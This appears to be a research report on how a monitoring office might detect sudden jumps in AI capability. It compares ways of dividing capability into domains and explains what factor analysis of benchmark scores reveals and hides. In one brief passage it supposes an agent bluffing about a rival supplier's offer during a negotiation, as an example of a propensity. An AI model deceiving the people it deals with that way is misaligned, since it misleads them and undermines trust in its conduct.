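The cyber case involved two problems. The first was that the best-known public index wasn't measuring the domain well, although AISI was. The office could have closed that gap almost for free by reading AISI's reports. The second was that the tests kept saturating, and the only remedy for that is to spend money early. If AI's abilities double every 4.7 months, a range that takes five months to build has to be a little over twice as hard as today's models can manage just to match the models available when it opens. Zero Energy was far too hard for GPT-5.6 Sol, yet it was saturated before its first round of tests ended.

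Decompilation comes closest to a domain that nobody measured. Hobbyists kept records and a benchmark existed by October, but nobody whose job was to monitor AI appears to have been reading the records. In December 2025, somebody had to notice one hobbyist's report that a coding agent was making fast progress on work that usually took a team years. Subscribing to a specialist's results or using a harder test would not have helped.

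These cases leave out any domain that nobody was measuring, as would any similar collection, because a leap has to be noticed before it can be listed.

For that reason the cases can't provide a failure rate. Suppose 20 domains jump in a year and observers completely miss 5 of them. Anyone who collects examples afterwards can draw only on the other 15 and will find no complete misses, although the true rate is one in four. Journalists add an opposite bias because they write about surprises. If observers recognized 10 of those 15 jumps promptly and 5 late, the famous examples will mostly be the late ones. The cases don't show which bias is larger.

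Reliably estimating how often observers miss jumps would require fixing a list of domains and a definition of a jump in advance, then carefully checking every domain on the list, including those that seemed quiet. It would also require far more than three cases. If observers had missed one of three randomly chosen jumps, the 95% confidence interval for the true miss rate would still run from about 1% to 91%. These three jumps also weren't independent. GPT-6 Astra alone was behind much of the advance in both network attacks and decompilation, so those two jumps were partly one event observed by different people.

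## Ways to divide AI capability into domains

Counting missed jumps reliably requires a list of domains fixed in advance. The office's list of five isn't ready for this use because its domains are defined in different ways and overlap. Coding and science are subjects, persuasion is an effect on other people, autonomous work is a way of working, and physical tasks are those that need a body. A coding job that runs unsupervised overnight therefore counts as both coding and autonomous work, and a chemistry experiment run by a robot counts as both science and a physical task.

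Researchers have proposed several more systematic divisions, and an example that is hard to classify helps to compare them. Suppose an AI agent has four days to buy 40 laptops for a school. On Monday it emails three suppliers for prices. On Tuesday one offers a discount that expires on Thursday at noon, and the agent uses it to bargain with the other two. On Wednesday it works out whether a longer warranty justifies a higher price. On Thursday it must remember the deadline, judge whether a supplier's "final offer" is really final, and place the order. The office tracks autonomous work but not persuasion, so it might not notice AI suddenly becoming very good at such purchases if it classed them as persuasion.

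### Dividing by mental ability

Psychologists have sorted human abilities for more than a century, and several divisions of AI capability borrow from their work. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a Google DeepMind paper (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), lists ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing text, speech or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing and monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, draw on several of the eight.

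Burnell and colleagues also propose a three-stage protocol for measuring these faculties. Evaluators first give the AI system a wide range of tasks that target each faculty, using private questions that an independent party has checked. A large, representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education then does the same tasks under the same conditions. Finally, the evaluators calculate what percentage of those people the system outperforms on each faculty. For example, a system might outperform 95% of people at reasoning and 30% at learning.

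That percentage can't go above 100, so an AI system's profile would stay the same if it went from slightly better than the best person in the sample to vastly better. The faculties also cut across familiar subjects such as coding. In the full list, understanding code belongs to perception, writing it to generation, knowledge of it to memory, and algorithmic problems to problem solving. A jump in coding ability would therefore be spread over four faculties, each of which also covers other skills.

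Negotiating the laptop purchase falls under social cognition, next to persuasion and deception, but remembering Thursday's deadline falls under memory, planning the four days under executive functions, and comparing prices under reasoning. An agent could score well on all of these and still handle the purchase badly. Burnell and colleagues accept this, and say tests of faculties can't replace tests of the whole job. They also expect their list to be incomplete. AI systems can already perceive through LiDAR, which measures distance with laser light, and generate images directly. People can do neither, and Burnell and colleagues are sure AI will develop other abilities that don't fit the list.

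*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) also divides capability into ten components, but different ones. They are based on Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed by finding groups of tests on which the same people tend to do well. The components are general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, on-the-spot reasoning, working memory, long-term memory storage, memory retrieval, vision, hearing and speed. Each counts for 10% of an "AGI score", and a system that matches a well-educated adult on all ten gets 100%.

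GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57% on the measure by Hendrycks and colleagues. GPT-5's total combines full marks in mathematics and in reading and writing with zero for storing long-term memories, but a system that was mediocre at everything could get the same total. Because GPT-5 already had full marks in mathematics, AI's jump in research mathematics in 2026 could not have raised that component, and an office that relied on the score would have missed it. Hendrycks and colleagues intended this limit because they wanted to measure ordinary human abilities, not specialist skills.

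*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* proposes a different average, which makes weak components count for more. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) uses an adjustable exponent p:

score = [ (1/10) × Σ xᵢ^p ]^(1/p)

Here xᵢ is the percentage achieved on component i. With p = 1 this is the ordinary average. With p = ½, GPT-5's score drops from 57% to 49% and GPT-4's from 27% to 15%. A low p helps to reveal hidden weaknesses, but the office is looking for hidden strengths, which a low p hides even more than the ordinary average does. If GPT-5's hearing improved from 60% to 100%, the ordinary average would rise by 4 points and the p = ½ version by only 3.2.

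Building on an established theory also leaves some choices to the researchers' judgment. According to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), a standard version of the theory has 16 broad abilities, and the AGI definition leaves out six, mostly physical or sensory ones such as touch and smell. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) objects that the theory also doesn't determine how to weight or combine the scores.

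The AGI definition has no component for dealing with other people. It places both planning and judging whether a "final offer" is final under on-the-spot reasoning. Remembering on Thursday what a supplier wrote on Tuesday counts as long-term memory storage, on which GPT-5 scored zero. An agent could get through the week without that ability if it saved its emails and kept notes. Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately don't count such workarounds because they want to measure the underlying ability, so GPT-5's zero is a poor guide to whether an agent can buy the laptops.

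The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, divides AI capability into nine scales designed for policymakers. Six cover mental and social abilities: language, creativity, problem solving, social interaction, metacognition (including critical thinking) and knowledge (including learning and memory). The other three are vision, manipulation (handling objects) and robotic intelligence. A core group of 30 computer scientists, psychologists and assessment experts wrote the scales, and 25 researchers reviewed them, according to the OECD's *Constructing a framework to measure AI capabilities*. Each scale runs from level 1, for problems that AI has solved, to level 5, for everything that people can do. The OECD published the scales in June 2025 as a trial version. It had also drafted a scale for consciousness, which is in its technical report but not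 in the release.

A five-level scale is easy to explain to a minister, but each level covers a wide range of abilities. The OECD put both ChatGPT 4o and Sony's robot dog AIBO at level 2 for social interaction. ChatGPT had a good memory for past conversations but no body, while AIBO had a body but was worse at solving social problems. Either could improve a lot in one respect without reaching level 3. An agent that buys laptops by email would also be rated lower on this scale for having no body, even though a body wouldn't help it do the job. The other abilities it needs fall under language, problem solving, and knowledge, learning and memory.

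Many abilities have no suitable test, so the OECD's experts rely on their own judgment for those. This lets them cover more abilities, but it is slow. The trial ratings describe AI as of November 2024, seven months before publication.

### Dividing by work

The OECD considered dividing AI capability by work tasks but decided against it. It reasoned that a modern economy contains thousands or tens of thousands of distinct tasks, most of which combine several abilities that AI may acquire at different times.

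The US government's occupational database, O\*NET, deals with the first problem by arranging work in layers. The top layer has 41 generalized work activities, which are kinds of behavior found in many jobs. O\*NET's *Browse by Work Activities* sorts them into four groups: taking in information, mental processes, physical and technical output, and interacting with others. The layers below are intermediate activities, detailed activities, and the tasks of each occupation, in that order. Singulariki's *What work is made of*, a website built on O\*NET data, counts 2,083 detailed activities.

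The laptop purchase again splits, this time across several of O\*NET's 41 activities, although a professional buyer would at least recognize the pieces. Finding the suppliers would be "Getting Information", and choosing between them would be "Making Decisions and Solving Problems". Getting a supplier to lower a price could be "Resolving Conflicts and Negotiating with Others", but the definition of that activity begins with complaints, disputes and grievances, none of which the school has. It could just as well be "Selling or Influencing Others", which includes getting people to change their minds.

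The detailed layer doesn't remove the ambiguity. Singulariki's *Negotiate agreements to resolve disputes* places that activity under "Negotiate contracts or agreements", which in turn falls under the broad activity for conflicts and negotiation. The activity covers eight tasks in six occupations. None of these labels distinguishes a ten-minute negotiation from a four-day one, though for AI that difference may matter more than whether the negotiation concerns a dispute or a sale.

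O\*NET also leaves out abilities that employers take for granted. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* criticizes its list of skills for concentrating on what sets one worker apart from another. For example, employers assume applicants know that a hidden object still exists, but this was among the weakest abilities of the AI systems in that study. O\*NET also misses unpaid work. The hobbyists who decompiled old video games had no occupation for it to describe, and their work would be a tiny part of working with computers, one of its 41 broad activities.

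Domains based on abilities can be linked to domains based on work. In 2026 the OECD rated how much of each of its nine capabilities different occupations require, and compared this with what AI can do. The ratings cover about 900 occupations, according to InvestmentNews' *OECD maps AI's biggest job risks* (2026). With ratings like these, the office could list the jobs that a rise in one ability might affect. But the ratings would leave out any ability that the nine scales don't cover.

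### Rating tasks instead of sorting them

All these divisions break up the laptop purchase because each part of it has to go in a category. *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2026) describes a method called ADeLe, for "annotated demand levels", which rates how much a test question demands on each of 18 scales instead of assigning it to a category. Eleven scales cover general abilities, such as logical reasoning and understanding other people's minds. Five cover areas of knowledge. The last two cover other things that make a question hard: how unusual it is and its "volume", which rises with the time a competent person would need.

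Level 0 means that a question doesn't require the ability. Above that, roughly one person in 10^(level − 1) could answer correctly, so about one in 100 could at level 3 and one in 10,000 at level 5. These proportions are a rule of thumb that the team has not yet calibrated properly. GPT-4o used written rubrics to rate 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks, and its ratings agreed well with those of five human raters on a sample.

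To measure a model's logical reasoning, for example, the researchers take the questions that demand level 3 in logical reasoning and no more than level 3 in anything else, and calculate the model's success rate on them. They do the same at the other levels and fit a curve to the results. The model's ability is the level at which it would succeed half the time. Adding more hard questions would lower the model's average score but should leave the ability estimate roughly unchanged.

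The ratings help explain why one small DeepSeek model scored so differently on four benchmarks that their creators all present as tests of reasoning. It got 90.5% on GSM8K, 61.8% on the easy version of OlymMATH, 59.1% on GPQA and 13.3% on the hard version of OlymMATH. GSM8K makes low demands. GPQA requires less reasoning than the easy OlymMATH but also requires knowledge of science, which is why the model did slightly worse on it.

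Zhou and colleagues also checked whether benchmarks measure what their makers claim. They looked for questions that require the claimed ability at a good range of levels and require little of any other ability. None of the 20 benchmarks met both criteria well. A benchmark of medical calculation, for instance, mainly measured whether a model could find the relevant details in a long patient record. An office that used it as a science indicator would mostly be tracking that skill instead.

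Dividing capability by the demands that tasks make can also predict results on new tests, which helps check whether the categories are meaningful. Zhou and colleagues trained a program to predict from the ratings alone which questions a model would answer correctly. Given one question the model got right and one it got wrong, where guessing would be correct 50% of the time, the program identified the one it got right about 84% of the time on familiar types of task, 81% on new tasks and 75% on new benchmarks.

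The ADeLe paper reports that the alternative classifications it tested, including one by subject area, predicted results less well. But in a later essay, the ADeLe Team writes that the initial choice of scales matters little, provided that researchers then test how well the scales predict results. The two statements are compatible if the essay is about choosing between lists of abilities, such as ADeLe's and the OECD's, which the paper doesn't appear to compare. The essay's advice suits prediction better than monitoring, because good predictions on existing benchmarks can't reveal that a scale is missing if no benchmark requires the missing ability.

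For example, the rubrics could rate the laptop purchase as a whole, with a high rating for understanding other minds, a low one for arithmetic and a very high one for volume. But Zhou and colleagues included only tasks with a single objectively correct answer, which excludes negotiations because they can end well in many ways. The first version also covers only text, which leaves out robots.

The 18 scales also don't cover what an agent is inclined to do. Two agents may be equally able to bluff about a rival's offer, while only one does. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) proposes measuring such propensities as well as capabilities. The office's government would want to know about both, but a change in an agent's honesty differs in kind from a jump in its skill, so it deserves a separate indicator.

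### What a good division needs

A division suited to monitoring would place every ability that matters in exactly one domain. Each domain would be measurable and keep the same meaning from year to year, and a jump in one would suggest what harm might follow. The division would also leave room for abilities that no human has.

| | DeepMind | AGI definition | OECD | O\*NET | ADeLe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
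| Complete | Broad, but little on touch or smell | No physical or specialist skills | Includes robots | Paid human work only | Text only |
| No overlaps | Two faculties combine others | Mostly separate in people | Some overlap | Negotiating overlaps with influencing | Each task counts on many scales |
| Stable | Authors expect revisions | Rests on established theory | Trial version | Changes slowly | New scales leave old ones intact |
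| Measurable | Few tests for four faculties | By hand, task by task | Experts fill gaps | No tests of AI | Yes, but unevenly |
| Linked to harm | Flags persuasion and deception | No | Loosely | Loosely | Not yet |
| Open to non-human abilities | In later versions | No | In later versions | No | If people can describe them |

No division meets all six conditions, partly because the conditions conflict. Adding an "everything else" domain makes any list complete, but nobody can test such a domain. Stability also conflicts with openness. The OECD points out that human abilities hardly change, so a framework built on them will stay useful until AI exceeds the full human range. That is a good reason to use such a framework for abilities in which AI is still behind people, but for mathematics or network attacks, the office needs a scale that continues past the human level.

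Zhou and colleagues plan to add new scales over time without changing the old ones, which seems the better compromise for a monitoring office. They also keep scales that currently reveal little. Before 2025, most models were so similar in reasoning that a reasoning scale barely distinguished them. The scale became one of the most informative once models trained to reason step by step arrived, and anyone who had dropped it would have missed the change.

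All five ways of dividing capability are only weakly linked to harm. A government can do little with the knowledge that AI's working memory has doubled, because that might make fraud easier, make drug discovery easier, or have little effect. Burnell and colleagues come closest to linking capabilities to harm, because they name persuasion and deception separately and note that either could be harmful. But they place both under social cognition, where a single score would combine them with cooperation and reading facial expressions. Lists of dangerous capabilities start from the harm instead, though they also have gaps.

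The lists have different gaps, so the office can check each against the others. Comparing ADeLe with the OECD's robot scales would show that ADeLe doesn't cover physical tasks, and comparing the AGI definition with O\*NET, which includes negotiation, would show that the definition doesn't cover dealing with people. These comparisons wouldn't find an ability missing from all five lists. Such an ability is most likely to be one that people lack, because all five lists are based largely on what people do or can do.

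### How finely to divide

Any of these lists can use broader or narrower domains. If a domain is too broad, its average score can hide a jump in one part of it. Domains that are too narrow each get too few test questions for the office to tell a jump in capability from luck.

Suppose the office can afford 400 science questions a year, writes new ones each time, and knows that science consists of 20 equally important skills. AI's success rate is 50% on 19 of them and stays there. On the other skill, predicting how molecules behave, it leaps from 20% to 80% in a year. How large a change has to be before chance becomes an unlikely explanation depends on n, the number of questions in each domain:

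margin = 1.96 × √(0.5 ÷ n)

This is the usual 95% margin for the difference between two yearly scores when success rates are around 50%. It is only a rough guide when n is very small.

| Domains | Questions in each | Rise in the affected domain | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | 3 points | ±7 |
| 4 | 100 | 12 points | ±14 |
| 20 | 20 | 60 points | ±31 |
| 100 | 4 | 60 points | ±69 |

With one broad domain, the leap raises the average by only 3 points, well within the margin. With 100 narrow domains, each skill is split into five, and the office sees a 60-point rise in each of the five but can't trust any single result. Only the division into 20 domains gives a clear signal. Even then, about one of the 20 will move past its margin each year by chance, so the office should retest a domain before alerting anyone.

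Twenty domains work here only because the leap covered exactly one skill. If AI had improved at only a fifth of that skill, such as predicting the behavior of one class of molecules, the affected domain would have risen by 12 points and the office would have seen nothing unusual. If AI had leapt ahead across half of science at once, a single domain would have been enough. So how finely to divide capability depends on how much each jump covers, which the office doesn't know in advance.

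Even a collection as large as ADeLe's has too few questions for some abilities. Zhou and colleagues could use 3,785 of their 16,108 questions to isolate knowledge of natural science, because some other demand was higher in the rest. For understanding other people's minds, the ADeLe Team's published counts add up to only 343, with 13 at the highest level. In their 2025 preprint, Zhou and colleagues found that most of the benchmarks didn't require this ability at all. An advance in it would therefore be hard to confirm, even though it is the ability a negotiating agent needs most.

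The office can choose or change the level of detail after testing if it labels every question with its subject, the abilities it demands and the work it resembles, and keeps each individual result as well as the totals. If someone later suspects a leap in capability with one class of molecules, the office can regroup the old results to check. Regrouping can't cover anything the original questions left out, but it takes almost no extra work. It can also make domains broader. If scores on two of the 20 skills always rise and fall together, the office can pool their questions and cut the margin of error from 31 points to 22.

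## What benchmark correlations reveal and conceal

Performance might be correlated across whole domains, as it can be between two skills within science. If models that do better at coding nearly always do better at science, the office can learn a good deal about models' ability at science from its coding tests, and perhaps something about their ability at persuasion and physical tasks, which it doesn't test.

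Benchmarks generally rank models in a similar order. Epoch AI publishes rank correlations between the benchmarks it follows, where 1 means two benchmarks put the models in the same order and 0 means the two orders are unrelated. The median is 0.73. It is 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories.

A correlation of 0.68 allows only rough predictions of one score from another. If we treat it as an ordinary correlation, one score accounts for 0.68², or 46%, of the variation in the other. Using the first score to guess the second would give a typical error only 27% smaller than guessing the average every time.

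The correlation between two benchmarks also depends on which models are compared. Epoch AI points out that models released years apart will rank the same way on almost any test. Suppose each score is the sum of a general part, which both benchmarks share, and a part specific to the benchmark, which has a variance of 1. Among models from the past six years, the general part might have a variance of 9, giving a correlation of 9 ÷ (9 + 1) = 0.9. Among models from the past three months, it might have a variance of 1, giving a correlation of 1 ÷ (1 + 1) = 0.5. The office mostly wants to know about the newest models, so the lower figure is the relevant one.

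### From a table of scores to a general factor

Researchers can look for a pattern in all the correlations at once with factor analysis, which psychologists developed to study human intelligence tests. They start from a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. Because benchmarks use different scales, they standardize each column by subtracting its average from every score and dividing the result by the column's standard deviation. Every column then has an average of 0 and a variance of 1.

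The next step is to calculate the correlation between each pair of benchmarks across models. In an invented example, the correlation is 0.72 between coding and science, 0.63 between coding and visual puzzles, and 0.56 between science and puzzles. One possible explanation is that models differ in a single hidden ability, called a factor, and that each score reflects this ability plus something specific to the test. A benchmark's correlation with the factor is its loading. If this explanation is right, the correlation between two benchmarks is the product of their loadings. Loadings of 0.9 for coding, 0.8 for science and 0.7 for puzzles fit the example exactly, since 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63 and 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56.

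The square of a loading is the share of a benchmark's variation that the factor accounts for, which is 81% for coding but only 49% for puzzles. With more benchmarks, one factor may not be enough, and the general formula allows for several:

z = λ₁f₁ + λ₂f₂ + … + e

Here z is a model's standardized score on a benchmark, the f's are the model's hidden abilities, the λ's are the benchmark's loadings on those abilities, and e is the part of the score specific to that benchmark.

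Researchers decide how many factors to keep by looking at the eigenvalues of the correlation table. The first eigenvalue is the most variance that any single weighted sum of the benchmarks can capture. The second is the most that another weighted sum can capture while being uncorrelated with the first, and so on. The eigenvalues add up to the number of benchmarks because each benchmark's scores are scaled to a variance of 1. In the example they are 2.28, 0.45 and 0.27, so one weighted sum captures 76% of the total. If the three benchmarks were unrelated, every eigenvalue would be 1.

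In a small table, though, chance alone will push the first eigenvalue above 1. To account for this, researchers using parallel analysis generate many tables of random numbers of the same size, and keep a factor only if its eigenvalue is larger than the same-ranked eigenvalue in 95% of them.

Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, applied this method to a leaderboard run by the testing company Artificial Analysis, as of July 6, 2026. The data covered 12 benchmarks and 421 configurations, each of which is a model at one reasoning setting, but only 96 configurations had scores on all 12 benchmarks. The first eigenvalue was 9.53, far above the random threshold of 1.79. The second was 0.91, below its threshold of 1.57, so Zhu kept one factor. A factor like this, which explains most of the differences between models, is called a general factor.

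Zhu also reports that the first factor in a three-factor version of the analysis accounts for 74.5% of the variance the benchmarks share. The figure comes from that version because a single factor would account for 100% by definition. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, also found one factor across 156 models and 10 benchmarks. Their scores came from Artificial Analysis as well, so this is only partly an independent confirmation.

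### An index that assumes one factor

Most tables of AI scores are full of gaps. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) uses 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, which leaves about four in five cells empty. Its method, which Epoch AI uses for the ECI, handles the gaps by assuming from the start that one number describes each model's capability. It uses the formula from the cybersecurity example, in which a score depends on α × (C − D), the benchmark's slope times the gap between the model's capability and the benchmark's difficulty. The method can therefore compare two models that took different tests, as long as a third model took both. Suppose α is 1 for two benchmarks, and one model scores 73% on the easier benchmark and 27% on the harder. Its capability is then one unit above the easier benchmark's difficulty and one unit below the harder one's,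 so the two difficulties are two units apart. If a second model scores 50% on the easier benchmark and a third scores 50% on the harder, the third is two units more capable than the second.

Ho and colleagues fit C, D and α to the whole table so that the predicted scores are as close as possible to the actual ones. Many sets of values fit equally well, because adding the same amount to every C and D leaves C − D unchanged, and doubling every C and D while halving every α leaves α(C − D) unchanged. They therefore fix the difficulty D of one old benchmark at 0 and its α at 1.

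For benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the statistical model accounted for 81% of the variation on average. Its prediction errors followed a pattern. Claude models scored higher than predicted on a coding benchmark and lower on one that uses images, while some Gemini models did the reverse.

The balance of a single index also depends on which benchmarks it includes. Ho and colleagues say that theirs probably leans toward mathematics and reasoning, and that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would in effect double its weight. A domain with only one benchmark has little influence on the index. If a model has taken 20 benchmarks with similar slopes and improves sharply on one of them, its index will rise by at most about a twentieth of that improvement.

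Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* examines what remains after the general dimension is removed. It uses principal component analysis, which, unlike the related method of factor analysis, doesn't separate what benchmarks share from what is specific to each. The first component captured about half the variance. The second was borderline under parallel analysis. Models that scored high on the second component were good at agentic tasks, such as operating a computer, but weak at understanding video and at the hardest mathematics. The five highest-scoring models were all versions of Claude, hence the name "Claudiness". The analysis estimated missing scores from those of similar models, which makes such a small component less certain.

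### Why the number of factors varies

Other researchers have found more factors than Zhu. Kearns (2025) kept five in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, and Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025) kept eight in *From Benchmarks to Skills*.

| Analysis | Rows | Columns | Rule for keeping factors | Factors kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu | 96 configurations | 12 benchmarks | Parallel analysis | 1 |
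| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 models | 10 benchmarks | Parallel analysis | 1 |
| Kearns | 4,395 models | 19 parts of one benchmark | Parallel analysis | 5 |
| Maimon and colleagues | 60 models | 44 tasks | Eigenvalue above 1, and 85% of variance | 8 |

The number of factors depends heavily on the rule used to choose it. On Zhu's table, a criterion that more readily accepts extra factors when they improve the fit favored four factors instead of one. Maimon and colleagues' rule of keeping eigenvalues above 1 doesn't account for chance. A table of random numbers with 60 rows and 44 columns would have about 18 such eigenvalues. Some of their eight factors are also weak. The strongest loading on "social and ethical judgment" is 0.38, so that factor explains at most 14% of the variation in any task. However, the researchers found that the factors changed little when they removed 30% of the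 models at random, and they don't claim that eight is the one correct number.

The size and contents of the table matter too. Kearns's table has thousands of rows, so chance alone produces only weak correlations. The largest eigenvalue in a random table of that size would be only about 1.1, so a factor far too weak to pass in Zhu's table could pass in Kearns's. Kearns's columns are the subtasks of BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of short reasoning problems, and some are nearly duplicates. Two that involve recalling details from a list had a correlation of 0.93, while a test of sports knowledge and a puzzle about who is lying had a correlation of 0.11. Several similar tests can form a factor of their own, but a single test of an unusual ability can't.

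The scale of the scores can also change how dominant the largest factor appears. In Kearns's raw percentages, the largest factor accounted for 72% of the shared variance. When Kearns converted them to a scale that stretches differences near the top and bottom, the three largest factors accounted for 41%, 37% and 14%. But a similar conversion of Zhu's table raised the first factor's share to 91.8%.

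Both researchers also tested whether the general factor reflects something simpler. Kearns suspected that it mostly reflected model size. Controlling for size lowered the average correlation between subtasks from 0.64 to 0.48, so size explains some of the correlation but far from all of it. Zhu didn't have sizes for most of the newest models, so controlled for release date instead. The first factor's share fell from 74.5% to 59.6%, but the 95% interval for the change ran from a fall of 32.7 points to a rise of 5.3.

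A version of the ECI from August 2026 gives each model four abilities instead of one: abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge, agent work and older question-answering tests. It also includes people with different levels of expertise. It predicted left-out scores much better than a version with one ability. But only 6% of its table of scores was filled, and repeated runs produced different sets of abilities. The runs agreed on the abilities only after the researchers added assumptions, such as that experts are at least as good as ordinary people at everything and that new releases usually improve on old ones. Even then, four of the ten runs placed the human groups differently, which shifted by months or years the forecasts of when AI would overtake those groups.

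### Predicting a benchmark nobody ran

For the office, the number of factors matters less than whether scores in watched domains can predict scores in an unwatched one. Zhu tested something close to this with four of the 12 benchmarks, those that imitate paid professional work or jobs that require several tools. These "economic" benchmarks, as Zhu calls them, didn't form a separate factor under parallel analysis. Zhu then hid each one in turn and predicted the models' scores on it from the other 11.

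With a linear method, the plain average of the other scores accounted for 77% of the variation in the hidden scores. Using three factors instead of the average raised that to 81% and reduced the mean squared error by 0.037 in standardized units (95% interval 0.019 to 0.055). With two decision-tree methods, the extra factors increased the error by 0.23 and 0.18, although those methods were less accurate to begin with.

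The linear result and the finding of a single factor can both hold because the two tests have different thresholds. With 96 rows, parallel analysis can distinguish a second factor from chance only if that factor captures as much variance as about one and a half benchmarks, whereas the prediction test requires only a small, consistent improvement. The three factors also improved predictions for the eight other benchmarks, by 0.048 on average, so they seem to have captured something about the whole table rather than about economic work in particular.

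The 77% is probably too optimistic for a domain without any tests. When Zhu hid one economic benchmark, the other three could still help predict it. The office's position with persuasion is more like having all four hidden at once. Zhu calls that the sharper test but didn't run it.

In another harder test, Kearns predicted how the top 20% of models would score on one subtask. Kearns estimated all the models' abilities from the other 18 subtasks, then used the lower-scoring 80% of models to learn how those abilities related to the remaining subtask. On the puzzle about who is lying, the squared error was ten times as large for the top models as for the rest. On one of the list-recall tasks, it was smaller for the top models. An office that cares most about the best models would need to know which of these tasks persuasion resembles, and it can only learn that by testing persuasion.

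### Deep or contingent?

How far the office can trust such predictions depends on why there is a general factor. Epoch AI describes two possible worlds. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs how well models do at seemingly unrelated tasks, and developers can improve models only by raising that ability. In the "contingent" world, models have many separate abilities that each take their own work to improve. Scores still rise together because customers want models that can do many things and developers pay for all the work at once.

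AI systems have developed both narrow and broad capabilities. AlphaGo played the board game Go better than any person and could do nothing else. Early large language models learned only to predict the next word in ordinary web text, yet they overtook specialized programs on many language tasks.

In the deep world, a model's persuasive ability rises with its general ability even if nobody trains it to persuade, so a jump in the general index is also a warning about persuasion. In the contingent world, persuasion improves only when somebody invests in it, so it could stay flat while the index rises or improve sharply while the index barely changes. Past correlations would mostly reflect developers' past spending and could break down as soon as a developer changed its priorities. In that case, the office might learn more about persuasion from the training data developers buy than from the index.

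Epoch AI takes Claudiness as weak evidence for the contingent world. Anthropic concentrated on coding agents, and its models didn't become exceptional at advanced mathematics as a by-product. Developers' heavy spending on training tasks for particular industries also supports the contingent world, though it doesn't prove that the gains stay within those industries. The 2026 advance in decompilation fits the deep world somewhat better, since there was probably little customer demand for decompiling old video games. But decompilation is similar to programming, on which developers were already spending heavily. Gains may well spread to similar tasks and shrink as tasks become less similar, in which case coding scores would predict decompilation ability well but persuasion ability poorly.

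A direct test would be to give models a benchmark that measures something unusual and see whether the results follow the general factor. Epoch AI proposes this but notes two obstacles. Outsiders don't know what was in a model's training data, so they can't be sure what is unusual for it. And benchmarks that the best models do badly on tend to attract the most attention, which would make failures look more common than they are.

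Haznitrama and colleagues in effect ran a small version of this test, with ten models and three tasks adapted from assessments of human patients. The models' average score on these tasks correlated at 0.86 with their average on standard benchmarks, as the deep explanation predicts. One part of the set, in which models see a grid of shapes and choose the missing piece, correlated at only 0.09. With so few models, however, that result is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.7.

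### Growth rates and shared weaknesses

Even a perfect correlation between two domains doesn't show how fast each is improving. Suppose a developer releases a model every five months. The models' time horizon starts at 10 minutes in both domains, then doubles every 3 months in one and every 20 months in the other. If a researcher takes logarithms of the horizons, as is usual, and standardizes them within each domain, the two sets of scores are identical.

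| Month of release | Fast domain | Slow domain | Standardized, fast | Standardized, slow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 min | 10 min | −1.41 | −1.41 |
| 5 | 32 min | 12 min | −0.71 | −0.71 |
| 10 | 101 min | 14 min | 0 | 0 |
| 15 | 320 min | 17 min | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 20 | 1,016 min | 20 min | 1.41 | 1.41 |

The horizon grew a hundredfold in one domain and twofold in the other, but after standardizing, the columns are identical and their correlation is 1. Both domains would have the same loading on the general factor. Dividing by the standard deviation removed the difference in speed, as rank correlations would have. Adjusting for release date, as Zhu did, doesn't restore it, because that adjustment removes the trend over time. To see growth rates, the office has to keep the original measurements, such as horizons in minutes, with any index it calculates from them.

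Standardizing also subtracts each column's average, which removes any weakness that all models share. If three models score 90, 92 and 94 on essays and 10, 12 and 14 on folding laundry, the correlation is again 1, although all three write well and fold laundry poorly.

*Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* found that average scores differed much more between abilities than between the six AI systems. On its logarithmic scale, factual memory averaged 5.59 across the systems and object permanence 0.29, while the systems' overall averages ranged only from about 2.6 to 3.7. A factor analysis would discard the gap of more than five units between the two abilities and use only the smaller differences between systems. The six systems come from two developers, so other systems may vary more.

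A shared weakness matters for monitoring because it can disappear from every model at once. If a new training method helped all models understand hidden objects well, the column's average would rise sharply, but the correlations might not change at all.

### Domains outside the table

A factor's share of the variance depends on which benchmarks are included. Suppose that 10 of 12 benchmarks test coding and science and correlate perfectly, while the other two test persuasion and laundry and correlate with no other benchmark. The eigenvalues are 10, 1 and 1, followed by nine zeros. The first component captures 83% of the variance, and with 96 models the eigenvalues of 1 fall well below the random threshold of 1.57. A researcher would therefore report one dominant factor, even though two of the office's five domains are unrelated to it. Without the persuasion and laundry benchmarks, the first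 component would capture 100% of the variance.

In the version with all 12 benchmarks, the office could at least see the problem from the loadings, since persuasion and laundry would have loadings of zero. So it should check the loading of each domain it cares about before relying on the headline share. It can't do this for a domain with no benchmark, because that domain has no loading.

Researchers also have to drop benchmarks with scores for few models, which are often the newest or most unusual. Zhu left out a test of long professional tasks because only 26 configurations had scores. Zhu also kept the only test involving images out of the main analysis because requiring it would have cut the 96 complete rows to at most 66. Old benchmarks can be just as uninformative. In the four-ability version of the ECI, the tests that most purely define the question-answering ability were last run on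 models from mid-2024 or earlier, so they don't measure current models.

### Fewer tests for ranking, more for surprises

A strong general factor lets the office rank models with fewer tests. Maimon and colleagues gave 20 models only 12 of their 44 tasks and estimated the remaining scores from the factors, with a mean squared error of 0.095. They also scored each task for redundancy and found that tests of whether a film review is positive added almost nothing to the others, while graduate-level science questions and a test of truthfulness added more. The office could probably drop many of its 500 programming problems and still tell which of two new models is generally better.

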